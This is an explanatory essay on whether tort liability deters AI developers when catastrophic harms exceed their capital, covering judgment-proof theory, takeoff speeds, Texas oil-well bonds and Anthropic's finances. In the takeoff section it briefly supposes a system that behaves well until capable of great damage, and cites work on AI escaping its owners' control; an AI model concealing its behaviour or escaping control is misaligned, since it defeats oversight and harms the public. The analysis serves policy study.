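# Whether liability deters AI developers when harms outpace their capital

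## How liability is meant to deter, and where a developer's capital limits it

Tort law lets people sue whoever harmed them for money. Several lawyers and economists have proposed it as a restraint on companies that develop advanced AI. They reason that a company will spend money to prevent its systems from causing harm if it expects to pay for that harm. This incentive is limited by how much the company can pay.

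A developer might be able to pay at most $100 billion, counting its assets, insurance and any new capital it could raise. If one of its systems causes $50 million of harm, the victims can sue, win and collect in full, and the company survives. If the system causes $10 trillion of harm, the company pays $100 billion and fails, and the victims get one cent on the dollar. The company would lose the same amount in a $100 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prefer the smaller disaster. How much liability would restrain the company depends on how much of the danger comes from losses above $100 billion, and on whether smaller losses happen first.

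### Why paying for harm should produce care

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes of tort law: compensating the injured, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers. The case for applying it to AI developers rests mostly on deterrence.

Economists explain deterrence through externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, gives the example of OpenAI selling a product that harms a third person when a customer uses it. The product's price does not reflect that risk, so neither seller nor buyer has a financial reason to reduce it. If the seller must pay the injured person, the risk becomes a cost to the seller.

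A company that must pay for all the harm it causes should take the right amount of care. Suppose a safety test costs $200,000 and would cut the chance of a $50 million harm from 2% to 1%. Expected harm is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The test lowers it by $500,000, so the test is worth running. A company that pays in full would run it, while a company that never pays for harm would save $200,000 by skipping it. Now suppose a second test, at the same price, would cut the chance from 1% to 0.8%. The company that pays in full would be right to skip this one, because it would prevent only $100,000 of expected harm.

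The company decided for itself which tests to run. Weil considers this the main advantage of liability over detailed safety rules, because the government doesn't need to know what makes an AI system safe, and the companies, which have most of the expertise, have to find out.

A tax on risk could in theory also deter developers. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, compares AI with climate change. A ton of carbon dioxide adds a fairly well-understood amount to climate risk, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular smokestack, so a tax suits carbon better than lawsuits do. The position is roughly reversed for AI, because officials would struggle to say how much risk a given training run adds, but once a system has hurt someone, investigators can often tell which system it was and who built it.

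### What a plaintiff must prove and can collect

Under negligence, a defendant pays only for harm caused by its own failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff, the person who sues, must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. To satisfy the causation requirement, the injury must typically also be one the defendant could reasonably have anticipated.

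Courts tend to judge care narrowly. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed so large a vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. By the same logic, a developer that ran all the standard tests before releasing a system would probably not be held liable, even if the mistake was releasing it at all.

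Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The law applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Sellers of defective products also face strict liability, with an exception for design defects that matters for software. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that since an influential 1998 restatement of American product law, courts have often judged these defects by weighing risk against usefulness, which is closer to negligence.

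Weil wants strict liability for advanced AI. Such liability affects the decision to build or release a system, and it rewards a developer for inventing precautions that are not yet standard. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, doubts that victims would gain, because a broad strict rule would duplicate insurance coverage and raise its total cost, and potential victims would lose overall if they valued the extra safety at less than the extra cost. That objection is strongest for everyday harms, which insurance can cover. It has little bearing on a $10 trillion loss, which neither strict liability nor negligence could make a $100 billion company pay in full.

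A plaintiff who wins collects compensatory damages, which cover the harm. Someone who negligently destroys $3,000 of property, for example, owes its owner $3,000. If the defendant behaved especially badly, a court may add punitive damages to punish or deter. Proposals for AI liability often rely on punitive damages because they could make a developer that causes a small accident also pay for the larger one it risked.

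### When damages exceed what the developer has

A judgment-proof defendant is one that cannot pay the damages a court would award. Some writers reserve the term for people with no assets, but Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, extends it to anyone who cannot pay everything they owe. That wider meaning suits AI companies, which may be very rich and still owe far more than they can pay. Shavell's simplest example is a person with $30,000 who might cause a $100,000 accident. That person can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on what they do.

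When a loss would exceed a developer's capital, the developer can have a financial reason to reject safety measures that are worth their cost. Suppose a $1 billion safety programme would lower the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand. The programme would prevent $10 billion of expected harm. But a developer with $100 billion in capital can't pay more than that in damages, so the programme would save it only $100 million in expected damages, and it would reject the programme on financial grounds.

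Shavell distinguishes between taking too little care and doing too much of a risky activity. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can lose no more than $100 million. It may then spend too little on running the plant safely. For an AI developer, the corresponding errors would be releasing a system too soon and testing it too little. The problem of too little care is less severe under a negligence rule, because a company that takes due care owes nothing and so has a stronger reason to take it.

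Weil describes three kinds of loss for which nobody could collect damages. Human extinction would leave no one to bring a suit. A sufficiently violent disruption would leave no working courts. And some losses are too large to compensate. If a system killed a million people, the award would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Together these losses make up uninsurable risk. Weil (2024) holds in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI falls in this category. Nobody has measured that share, and it depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, but it can be large even if the probability is low. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 trillion adds $10 million to expected harm, twice as much as a one-in-ten chance of losing $50 million.

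Liability would not cover every harm even if developers had more capital, because some harms give victims no legal claim. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of AI systems that spread misinformation or interfere with an election, which would be unlikely to give anyone grounds to sue. A victim also could not realistically sue a company for publishing research that led a rival to rush out a dangerous system.

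### Choosing a defendant who can pay

Several parties usually contribute to a harm, and the law can choose which of them to hold liable. After a school shooting, for example, it might choose the shooter, the shop that sold the gun or the company that made it (Erdil, 2024, *Liability regimes for AI*).

Erdil starts from an idea associated with the economist Ronald Coase. If the parties can bargain cheaply, it matters little whom the law holds liable, because they will shift the cost among themselves by contract. A gun shop that had to pay for shootings could require its customers to buy insurance, and insurers would charge dangerous customers more or refuse them. The cost would then fall on the people best placed to avoid the harm.

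The bargain fails if the law puts liability on someone who cannot pay. Most school shooters own almost nothing, so a huge damages award against them deters no more than a small one. Requiring gun buyers to carry insurance does not solve this, since a shooter who steals the gun will ignore that requirement too. Erdil proposes putting liability on the party least likely to be judgment-proof, usually the largest company in the chain, and letting it pass the cost along where it can. For example, a gun shop that had to pay for shootings with guns stolen from it would at least buy better locks.

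Erdil recommends that users pay if the main danger from AI is many modest misuses, because they can stop the misuse at the lowest cost and can often cover the damage. If a user could do enormous damage with a system, the user will be judgment-proof, so the developer should pay instead. Erdil therefore sees much of the disagreement over whom to hold liable as a disagreement about how large the harms will be. Erdil accepts that the rule favours big companies and may concentrate the industry.

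The argument for making the developer pay rather than the user seems sound, but Erdil concedes that a catastrophe could leave even the largest companies unable to pay. Adding more defendants helps only a little. In a reply to a commenter on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil estimates that letting victims collect from every responsible party would raise the largest payable harm by less than a factor of ten. Even a tenfold increase would turn $100 billion into $1 trillion, a tenth of the $10 trillion loss.

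### Slow and fast takeoff

Whether liability deters a developer depends on when the harms arrive as well as on how much the developer could pay. Discussions of that timing borrow the term "takeoff" from forecasts of AI progress, where it means the passage from AI at about human level to AI far beyond it. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* defines a soft, or slow, takeoff as one lasting years or decades and a hard, or fast, takeoff as one lasting minutes, days or months.

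Other definitions don't depend on how long takeoff lasts. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. This measures how smoothly growth speeds up, and smooth growth can still be very quick. According to *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a smooth takeoff may even finish sooner than an abrupt one, because developers use each improvement to help make the next. In Tom Davidson's forecast, which *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* likens to skiing down Mount Everest, AI's share of all human jobs, by economic value, rises from a fifth to 100% in about three years without any single large step.

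For liability, slow and fast takeoffs differ mainly in whether courts and companies have time to react. In a slow takeoff, AI capabilities grow gradually enough that institutions can respond to smaller harms before catastrophic ones occur. In a fast takeoff, capabilities grow so quickly that the first serious harm may already be catastrophic. By these definitions, Davidson's three years could count as either, depending on how soon the first harms appeared and how long the lawsuits took.

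The two words still bundle together two variables, and it helps to keep them apart:

- **The size of the losses.** Compared with the developer's capacity to pay, this settles how much of a given loss victims could collect.
- **The order and speed in which losses arrive.** This settles whether early cases can teach developers to expect liability before they make their most dangerous decisions.

The speed of an AI takeoff and the size of the harm can vary independently. A slow takeoff could bring a decade of $50 million lawsuits and still end in a $10 trillion loss. In a very fast takeoff, the first serious accident might cost only $50 million, which the developer could pay in full, but the developer might release several stronger systems before any court had ruled.

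People usually consider gradual progress safer because developers can study weaker systems before building dangerous ones. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* includes this argument and the counterargument that people may stop to examine a danger with a clear threshold, such as switching on a particle collider, while researchers who advance in small steps may never carefully evaluate the risk of any one step. Gradual progress also does not guarantee small accidents, since a system could behave well until it was capable of doing great damage.

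### Where the question came from

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, credit Summers (1983), Landes and Posner (1984) and Shavell (1986) with the first analyses of how insolvency affects an injurer's precautions. In *Foom Liability* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson applied the idea to AI that improves itself beyond its owners' control, and proposed strict liability, extra damages and compulsory insurance. Weil's law review article of January 2024 set out a fuller scheme for American tort law. Erdil's post that August addressed the narrower question of whom to hold liable.

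Anyone judging a liability rule for AI can ask three questions in order, since the later answers depend on the earlier ones. The first is how much of the expected harm the developer would bear, which requires a list of possible losses with their probabilities and an estimate of how much the developer could pay. The second is whether smaller harms would reach the courts early enough to change what developers do, and what would still restrain a developer if the first serious harm were already too large to pay for. The third is whether damages for near misses, compulsory insurance, shared funds or rules set in advance would supply the deterrence that is still missing.

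## Working out how much of the expected harm a developer would bear

To work out how much of the expected harm a developer bears, start with the loss distribution, which lists the possible losses and the probability of each. Then count each loss only up to W, the developer's capacity to pay. If W is $100 billion, a $10 billion loss counts in full and a $10 trillion loss counts as $100 billion. Multiplying each counted amount by its probability and adding up the results gives the developer's expected liability:

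Expected liability = p₁ × min(L₁, W) + p₂ × min(L₂, W) + …

Here L₁ is one possible loss, p₁ is its probability, and min(L₁, W) is the smaller of L₁ and W. Without the limit W, the same sum gives expected harm. Losses that would happen together should go on the list as a single total, because all the victims would have to share the same W. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) does the same calculation for a continuous range of losses, treating every loss above the limit as equal to the limit.

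### Two activities with the same expected harm

Suppose a developer with $100 billion is considering two activities. Activity A has a 10% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. Activity B has a 0.01% chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss. Expected harm is $1 billion a year in both cases, but the developer expects to pay 100 times as much for A as for B.

| | Activity A | Activity B |
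| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance of the loss | 10% | 0.01% |
| Size of the loss | $10 billion | $10 trillion |
| Expected harm per year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected liability per year | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Expected harm prevented by halving the chance | $500 million | $500 million |
| Developer's saving from halving the chance | $500 million | $5 million |
| Developer's saving from halving the size | $500 million | nothing |

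Suppose that, for either activity, a precaution costing $50 million a year would halve the chance of the loss. It would prevent $500 million a year in expected harm, ten times its cost. The developer would take it for A, because it would save the full $500 million in expected damages. For B it would save only $5 million, leaving the developer $45 million worse off. The precaution for B would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $1 trillion.

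Halving B's loss to $5 trillion would also prevent $500 million of expected harm, but it would save the developer nothing, because the developer would lose its $100 billion either way. No safety measure for B, even one that made the catastrophe impossible, could save the developer more than $10 million a year in damages, since that is all it expects to pay.

People disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but the probability doesn't change the share of a given loss that the developer bears, which is W divided by the loss. It bears 1% of a $10 trillion loss whether the chance is one in ten thousand or one in a hundred. The amount it should expect to pay does grow with the probability. If B's yearly chance were 1%, the developer would expect to pay $1 billion a year, and a $50 million precaution that halved the chance would save it $500 million. Liability can therefore motivate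 cheap precautions against a catastrophe the developer considers fairly likely, even though the developer would pay for only a hundredth of the damage. A developer that underestimates the danger would have less reason to take them.

A single figure for the whole company can mislead. A developer that did both A and B would cause $2 billion of expected harm a year and expect to pay $1.01 billion, or about half. But it would have the full incentive to prevent A's loss and only a hundredth of the right incentive to prevent B's, so a safety team told to minimise legal costs would work almost entirely on A.

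The formula assumes that victims always sue and win. If they would succeed only half the time, expected liability falls by half. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish this chance of escaping liability from insolvency, which earlier writers had often treated as the same problem. A developer that escapes half of all lawsuits still expects to pay more for a larger harm, and courts could in principle restore its incentive by doubling the damages when it loses. Doubling the damages for a $10 trillion loss would not help, because the developer couldn't pay the original sum.

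Liability is only one of the pressures on a developer. Customers may abandon a product that hurts them, whether or not anyone sues. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that such market pressure works best for small risks and for accidents involving a company's own products, and provides too little discipline for catastrophes that harm outsiders. Trout also lists pressures that can make companies less careful, including a race for market share, overconfidence and the prospect of a government bailout. So low expected liability does not prove that a developer will be reckless, but other incentives may not compensate for it when the risks are catastrophic.

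### Care under strict liability and negligence

Shavell modelled in 1986 how an injurer's care changes with its wealth. In the model, an accident causes a fixed loss, L, and the injurer can make the accident less likely by taking more care. Care is efficient when it minimises x + p(x)L, where x is the cost of care and p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care. At that point, spending one more dollar on care would lower expected harm by one dollar.

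Under strict liability, an injurer with wealth W below L minimises x + p(x)W instead (leaving aside any aversion to risk). It stops spending on care when another dollar would lower its own expected payment by less than a dollar. An injurer that could pay a tenth of the loss will spend a dollar on care only if that dollar prevents at least $10 of expected harm. The developer in activity B could pay only a hundredth, so each dollar it spends must prevent at least $100. Shavell finds that an injurer with very little wealth takes no care at all, and that above that level care increases with wealth.

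Under negligence, where due care removes all liability, an injurer compares the cost of that care with its whole expected liability. Under strict liability, it compares the cost with the reduction in its expected liability. Suppose a court would require a precaution that costs $8 million and halves the probability of B. The developer would skip the precaution under strict liability, because it saves only $5 million, but would take it under negligence, because it saves the full $10 million.

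The $50 million precaution is too expensive for the developer under both rules. It would pay for itself if W were $1 trillion under strict liability or $500 billion under negligence. Shavell likewise finds that under negligence injurers switch to efficient care while they are still too poor to pay the whole loss. Injurers too poor to switch take only as much care as they would under strict liability.

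Negligence has the greatest advantage over strict liability for precautions that remove a small part of the risk. A precaution that cut B's probability by a tenth would save the developer $1 million under strict liability and $10 million under negligence. If a precaution removed nearly all the risk, the two rules would give almost the same incentive.

This advantage depends on how courts treat causation. Half of the catastrophes in the $8 million example would have happened even with the precaution in place. If the careless developer had to pay only for the other half, taking the precaution would save it $5 million, just as under strict liability, so it would not take it. A court must also know which precaution to require, which will be difficult for a technology whose safety methods are new.

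Neither rule does much to keep the developer from engaging in activity B. Suppose B would earn $200 million a year before any damages. With expected harm of $1 billion, B should not go ahead. Under strict liability, the developer subtracts $10 million in expected damages from its $200 million and goes ahead. Under negligence, it can take due care and subtract only the cost of that care. Negligence is therefore slightly worse at deterring the activity, and it would be worse even if the developer could pay for all the harm.

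### Safety spending that would otherwise go to victims

Shavell's model treats care as effort that doesn't reduce the injurer's wealth, such as paying attention while driving. But much of an AI developer's care costs money, and victims can't collect money the developer has already spent. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that when care costs money, strict liability may lead an injurer that might go bankrupt to take too much care as well as too little, and making the injurer richer does not always make it more careful.

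Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, describe possible bankruptcy as a subsidy for care. If a company spends an extra dollar on care and an accident then bankrupts it, its victims collect a dollar less. When the chance of such an accident is p, each dollar of care costs the company an expected 1 − p dollars, or 70 cents if the chance is 30%. In their model, poor injurers still take too little care. As wealth rises, care rises past the efficient level, then drops back to it once the injurer is rich enough that paying damages in full is its cheapest option.

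The subsidy almost disappears when the ruinous loss is rare. If the developer bought the $50 million precaution for activity B, the remaining chance of catastrophe would be 0.005%, so the subsidy would be 0.005% of $50 million, or $2,500. The precaution would still leave the developer about $45 million worse off. Beard's result would matter more for a developer that thought its own ruin was likely. Even then, the subsidy would apply equally to money spent on salaries or advertising, so it would not favour safety.

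The comparison between strict liability and negligence also depends on whether care costs money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later response to Shavell, finds that when it does, injurers take more care under strict liability than under negligence. Miceli and Segerson find that negligence still produces efficient care over a wider range of wealth. Both can be true, because the extra care under strict liability may be more than is worthwhile. For a loss as rare as B's, spending on care barely changes what victims would expect to collect, so Shavell's simpler comparison is probably the better guide.

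### Preventing an accident and limiting its damage

All of these models assume that care makes an accident less likely but no less severe. Some precautions instead make an accident less severe but no less likely. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest give the example of a ship, where better navigation equipment makes a wreck less likely and lifeboats reduce the harm if one happens. For an AI developer, testing before release might lower the chance of a catastrophe, while a reliable way to shut down a misbehaving system might limit its damage.

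Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that when care can reduce only the size of an accident, not its likelihood, the injurer takes either the efficient amount of care or none. If it would lose everything anyway, it gains nothing by spending money to make the accident smaller. It will spend that money only if the smaller accident would leave it solvent and save it at least as much as the care costs.

That condition is harder to meet than it may seem. Suppose a shutdown system costing $50 million a year would reduce B's loss from $10 trillion to $50 billion, which the developer could pay in full. The system would prevent $995 million of expected harm, but the developer would not build it, because its expected liability would fall only from $10 million to $5 million. Under their formula, W would have to be at least the reduced loss ($50 billion) plus the cost of the measure divided by the probability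 of the accident ($500 billion), or $550 billion in total.

Many developers could invest in both kinds of care, and insolvency can then distort the balance between them. In *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (2004), the same two economists find that potentially insolvent injurers overspend only on measures that make accidents less likely. One cause is Beard's subsidy, and the other is substitution between the two kinds of care. A shipowner who saves money on lifeboats owes more for each wreck, and so may spend more on navigation than would make sense for a ship with lifeboats.

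Substitution would not make the developer overcautious about the largest losses. The shipowner overspends on navigation only if lifeboats would have brought the loss below what the owner can pay. If even the best shutdown system left a loss above $100 billion, the developer would spend too little on prevention and nothing on the shutdown system. It would have some reason to adopt a measure that made an accident both less likely and less harmful, as slowing down does for a driver, but only because of the lower likelihood.

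### Moving hazards into small companies

So far W has been fixed. But a company may be able to lower W for a particular hazard by handing the dangerous work to another company with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs that American companies did this. They focused on workplace hazards that cause disease long after exposure, because the delay gives companies many ways to avoid paying by the time victims fall ill.

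Ringleb and Wiggins ran a regression on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980. Liability rules changed in the early 1970s, which gave companies more reason to spin off hazardous tasks. They link the change to substantial shifts in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and suggest that spinning off hazards may be a significant problem. The evidence is indirect. Companies trying to escape liability would produce such a pattern, but entry figures do not record why anyone founded a firm, and much else changed in American industry over those years.

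An AI company could try something similar by having a thinly funded subsidiary run its riskiest systems. If the courts respected the separation, putting activity A into a subsidiary with $1 billion would cut expected liability from $1 billion a year to $100 million, a saving of $900 million. Doing the same with activity B would cut it from $10 million to $100,000, a saving of less than $10 million. The company would gain most from moving the risk of large losses that the parent could have paid, and those are the losses for which liability would otherwise work well.

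Other features of AI make the historical pattern less likely to repeat. A small independent company would struggle to raise the money to train the most capable models, although it could run a model someone else had trained. An AI catastrophe might also unfold too quickly for a developer to move its assets afterwards, whereas an employer whose workers fell ill decades later had plenty of time to do so. Courts can sometimes make a parent company pay for harm caused by its subsidiary, which Shavell lists among the possible remedies for judgment-proof injurers.

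### A bonding requirement for Texas oil producers

The oil and gas industry provides stronger evidence, because Texas changed how much small producers had to bear of their environmental costs. A producer that goes out of business may leave behind orphan wells, which are unplugged wells with no owner able to close them. These wells can leak methane or contaminate groundwater. In the online appendix to a 2019 study, Boomhower estimates that an average orphan well causes about $120,000 in damage, but cautions that the figure rests on strong assumptions. The smallest fifth of Texas producers each had less than about $27,000 in annual revenue, so many of them could not have paid for the damage from even one such well.

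In June 2001 the Texas legislature passed a law requiring all producers to post a bond or similar guarantee against these costs. An insurer that sold a bond promised to pay if the producer failed to, and set the price based on the producer's finances and safety record. The requirement took effect between March 2002 and February 2003, as each producer renewed its annual licence. The Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator, had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when the rule would apply to them. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this timing to separate the rule's effect from changes in oil prices and other events that affected all producers.

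Many small producers closed. The share of all producers leaving the industry each year rose by about 5 to 7 percentage points, from roughly 10%. Among the smallest fifth, it rose from 16.5% in the year before the rule took effect to 28% in the year it did. Among the largest fifth, it went from 7.0% to 7.1%. Output fell by about 5% on average among the smallest 80% of producers, and larger producers with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

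The environmental record improved as well:

- **Orphan wells.** Departing producers left 65% fewer orphan wells for each lease they had operated. Among the smallest 80% of producers the fall was 76%.
- **Water protection.** Violations of the rules fell by 25% overall and by 33% among the smallest 80%.
- **Blowouts.** Uncontrolled releases from wells fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. The estimated fall was 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison.

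The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that violations by large drillers did not change meaningfully, and that the small drillers with the worst records left the market. This is roughly what the judgment-proof model predicts, because companies that could already pay for the harm had little reason to change their behaviour when the state demanded a guarantee, while companies that had relied on bankruptcy had to become safer or leave.

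The evidence on closures and output is the most convincing, because producers came under the rule at different times for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. The environmental figures mostly compare the years before and after the change, so some other cause could have contributed. Boomhower checked the other rules the Railroad Commission adopted in 2001 and 2002 and found them mainly procedural. The comparison with Louisiana also makes a nationwide cause less likely, although the smaller estimate for blowouts suggests 69% may be too high.

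Despite the bonds, Texas has a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*, puts the bill for plugging wells and cleaning up the sites at $202 million. Small bonds may be part of the reason. *Managing Environmental Liability* found bonds too small to cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11 of the 13 states it compared.

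Producers can also pass their wells to companies with less to lose. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, studied hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023. Low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value companies. The transferred wells produced similar amounts in later years, but their new owners were less likely to plug them. Some of these sales probably made business sense, since a small company may run an old well more cheaply, but they also put cleanup costs on companies less able to pay.

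### From small drillers to large AI companies

A $100 billion AI company facing a $10 trillion harm is in the position of the small Texas producers, because the loss is 100 times what it could pay. The Texas evidence therefore gives some reason to expect that the company would take more care if it had to bear more of that loss. For a $50 million harm, the company is more like the large producers, which barely reacted to the bond requirement.

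The size of the effect in Texas is a poor guide to the effect in AI. Insurers there could set a price based on a producer's record because violations and abandoned wells were common. An AI developer's record of small accidents might reveal little about its chance of causing a catastrophe. The guarantees in Texas also covered costs that an insurer could pay, whereas no insurer could pay $10 trillion.

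Texas law also protected the public by ranking the state's claim on a producer for environmental costs ahead of secured lenders' claims. Boomhower points out that a company could otherwise escape liability by pledging all its assets to lenders, who would have first call on them after an accident. People suing an AI company would not ordinarily rank ahead of secured lenders, so its W could be well below the value of its assets.

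Much of the improvement in Texas may have come from replacing bad producers rather than reforming them. Thousands of companies pumped oil there, and when the weakest left, richer and safer ones took over most of their production. Few companies can build the most advanced AI systems, and none of them could pay for a $10 trillion loss. If one developer gave up activity B and another took it over, the second would have almost as little financial reason to prevent the catastrophe.

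## Estimating how much a frontier developer could pay

The examples so far gave the developer a round $100 billion. To estimate W for a real company, add up everything its victims could reach and subtract what other people would collect first:

W = cash and saleable assets + value of the surviving business + insurance + money a parent or backer must contribute − other creditors' share

The value of the surviving business is what buyers would pay for its future profits after the disaster, leaving aside the damages it owes. The company can turn those profits into cash by selling new shares or borrowing, or a bankruptcy court can keep it running and give its shares to victims. These methods all draw on the same value, so an estimate that adds the proceeds of a share issue to the value of future profits counts it twice.

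### Anthropic's cash and its creditors

Anthropic is the easiest developer to examine because it published its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Financials Overview* lists $131.7 billion in cash and investments at the end of June. Among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves, according to Williams (2026) in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. The public offering then raised about $91.6 billion, and a private share sale alongside it raised another $26.0 billion, according to overfeed.news' summary of the company's announcement, *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). Together, these sums come to roughly $250 billion, before subtracting fees and anything the company has spent since June.

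Victims might have to share that money with other creditors. In bankruptcy, secured lenders come first. Unsecured creditors, who ordinarily include people with damages awards, then divide what is left in proportion to their claims, and shareholders come last. Anthropic had $109.6 billion of debt at the end of June, but much of it was probably convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers those notes effectively converted already. If so, their holders would now rank behind victims, as shareholders.

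Anthropic's suppliers could take much more. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by November the company had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) looked at $630 billion of these contracts and found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70% of them by value, or $441 billion.

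Suppose a disaster ended Anthropic's business, left it with $250 billion in cash and produced $1 trillion in damages awards. If suppliers could claim the full $441 billion, victims would hold 69% of the claims and collect about $173 billion, or 17 cents on the dollar. The suppliers' claims would probably be smaller, because they would normally have to subtract whatever they earned by renting the computers to someone else. But the disaster might also reduce demand for AI computing everywhere, leaving few other customers for the machines.

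### Why market value overstates capacity to pay

Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price of $83 a share (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*), six times its $250 billion in cash. The other $1.25 trillion is what investors thought its future profits were worth, and those profits depend heavily on growth. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would need more than 30 years to bring in $250 billion.

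A disaster could stop the growth. If it halved the value of the business, Anthropic could pay about $875 billion, with $625 billion from the business and $250 billion from cash. If it destroyed 90% of the value, Anthropic could pay $375 billion. If the business became worthless, only the cash would remain, minus the suppliers' share.

A developer can also lose its staff. Trout points out that AI start-ups' main assets are their employees and intangible property such as algorithms and brands, which are hard to sell when a company fails. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, and in November 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the company's board resigned. After a disaster, employees whose shares had become worthless would have even less reason to stay.

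A developer also could not count on raising money after a disaster as easily as Anthropic did in November, because new investors will rescue a company only if it is worth more than it owes. Suppose a developer's business and cash were worth $400 billion in total and it owed victims $1 trillion. If investors put in another $100 billion, all of it would go to the victims and the investors' shares would still be worthless.

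A rich owner may not increase what a developer can pay, either. Trout considered xAI, the developer founded by Elon Musk, less likely than other start-ups to be judgment-proof, partly because Musk was then worth about $374 billion. But shareholders do not ordinarily owe a company's debts. Musk could have chosen to rescue xAI, but would have had a financial reason to do so only if the company was worth more than the rescue cost. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which would not ordinarily owe xAI's debts unless it had guaranteed them or helped to cause the harm.

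### What insurance could add

The largest accident and liability policies, sold to customers such as airlines and nuclear operators, appear to be in the low billions of dollars. Trout estimates that a company with several such policies might have at most $10 billion to $20 billion of cover. Adding $20 billion would increase Anthropic's $250 billion by only 8%, but it would raise W from $1 billion to $21 billion for a start-up.

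An AI developer might not collect that much from its insurers after a catastrophe. Trout expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single error, however many people sue over it. If a policy pays up to $5 million per error and one error leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

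Anthropic warned in its S-1, the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public, that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm AI incidents could cause, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It added that one insurer, or the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

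Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, highlights two further disclosures. Anthropic had promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit, which could add to the claims against it after a disaster. It had also agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. Anthropic could easily afford the difference, but the settlement was far below the $20 billion that Trout treats as the limit of commercial insurance.

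*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also reports Anthropic's statement that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This statement is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, since companies list remote dangers in these filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. The warning about insurance is more informative, because Anthropic knows what its policies cover.

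American property and casualty insurers, which cover accidents, property damage and liability, had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023. The surplus is the amount by which their assets exceed what they expect to owe. No single developer could draw on all of it, because the same money backs everyone else's policies. Trout estimates very roughly that those policies provide $30 trillion to $45 trillion of coverage in total.

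### Whether developers could survive a $20 billion liability

Based on the ceiling on commercial insurance, Trout asked whether a sudden $20 billion liability would leave a developer unable to pay. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay. Each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and was highly profitable. Many of the start-ups probably could not pay. Anthropic might also have been unable to, with annualised revenue of about $2 billion and a valuation of about $60 billion, although Trout thought it the start-up most likely to be able to raise more money.

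Anthropic would now pass easily. Its $250 billion is more than 12 times the liability, and it could have paid from the money it held before going public. The large groups should still pass. By Williams's ranking, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had smaller cash reserves than Anthropic in June 2026, but they could also draw on profits from businesses such as advertising, shopping and cloud computing. A disaster caused by one of their AI systems might leave much of that income intact.

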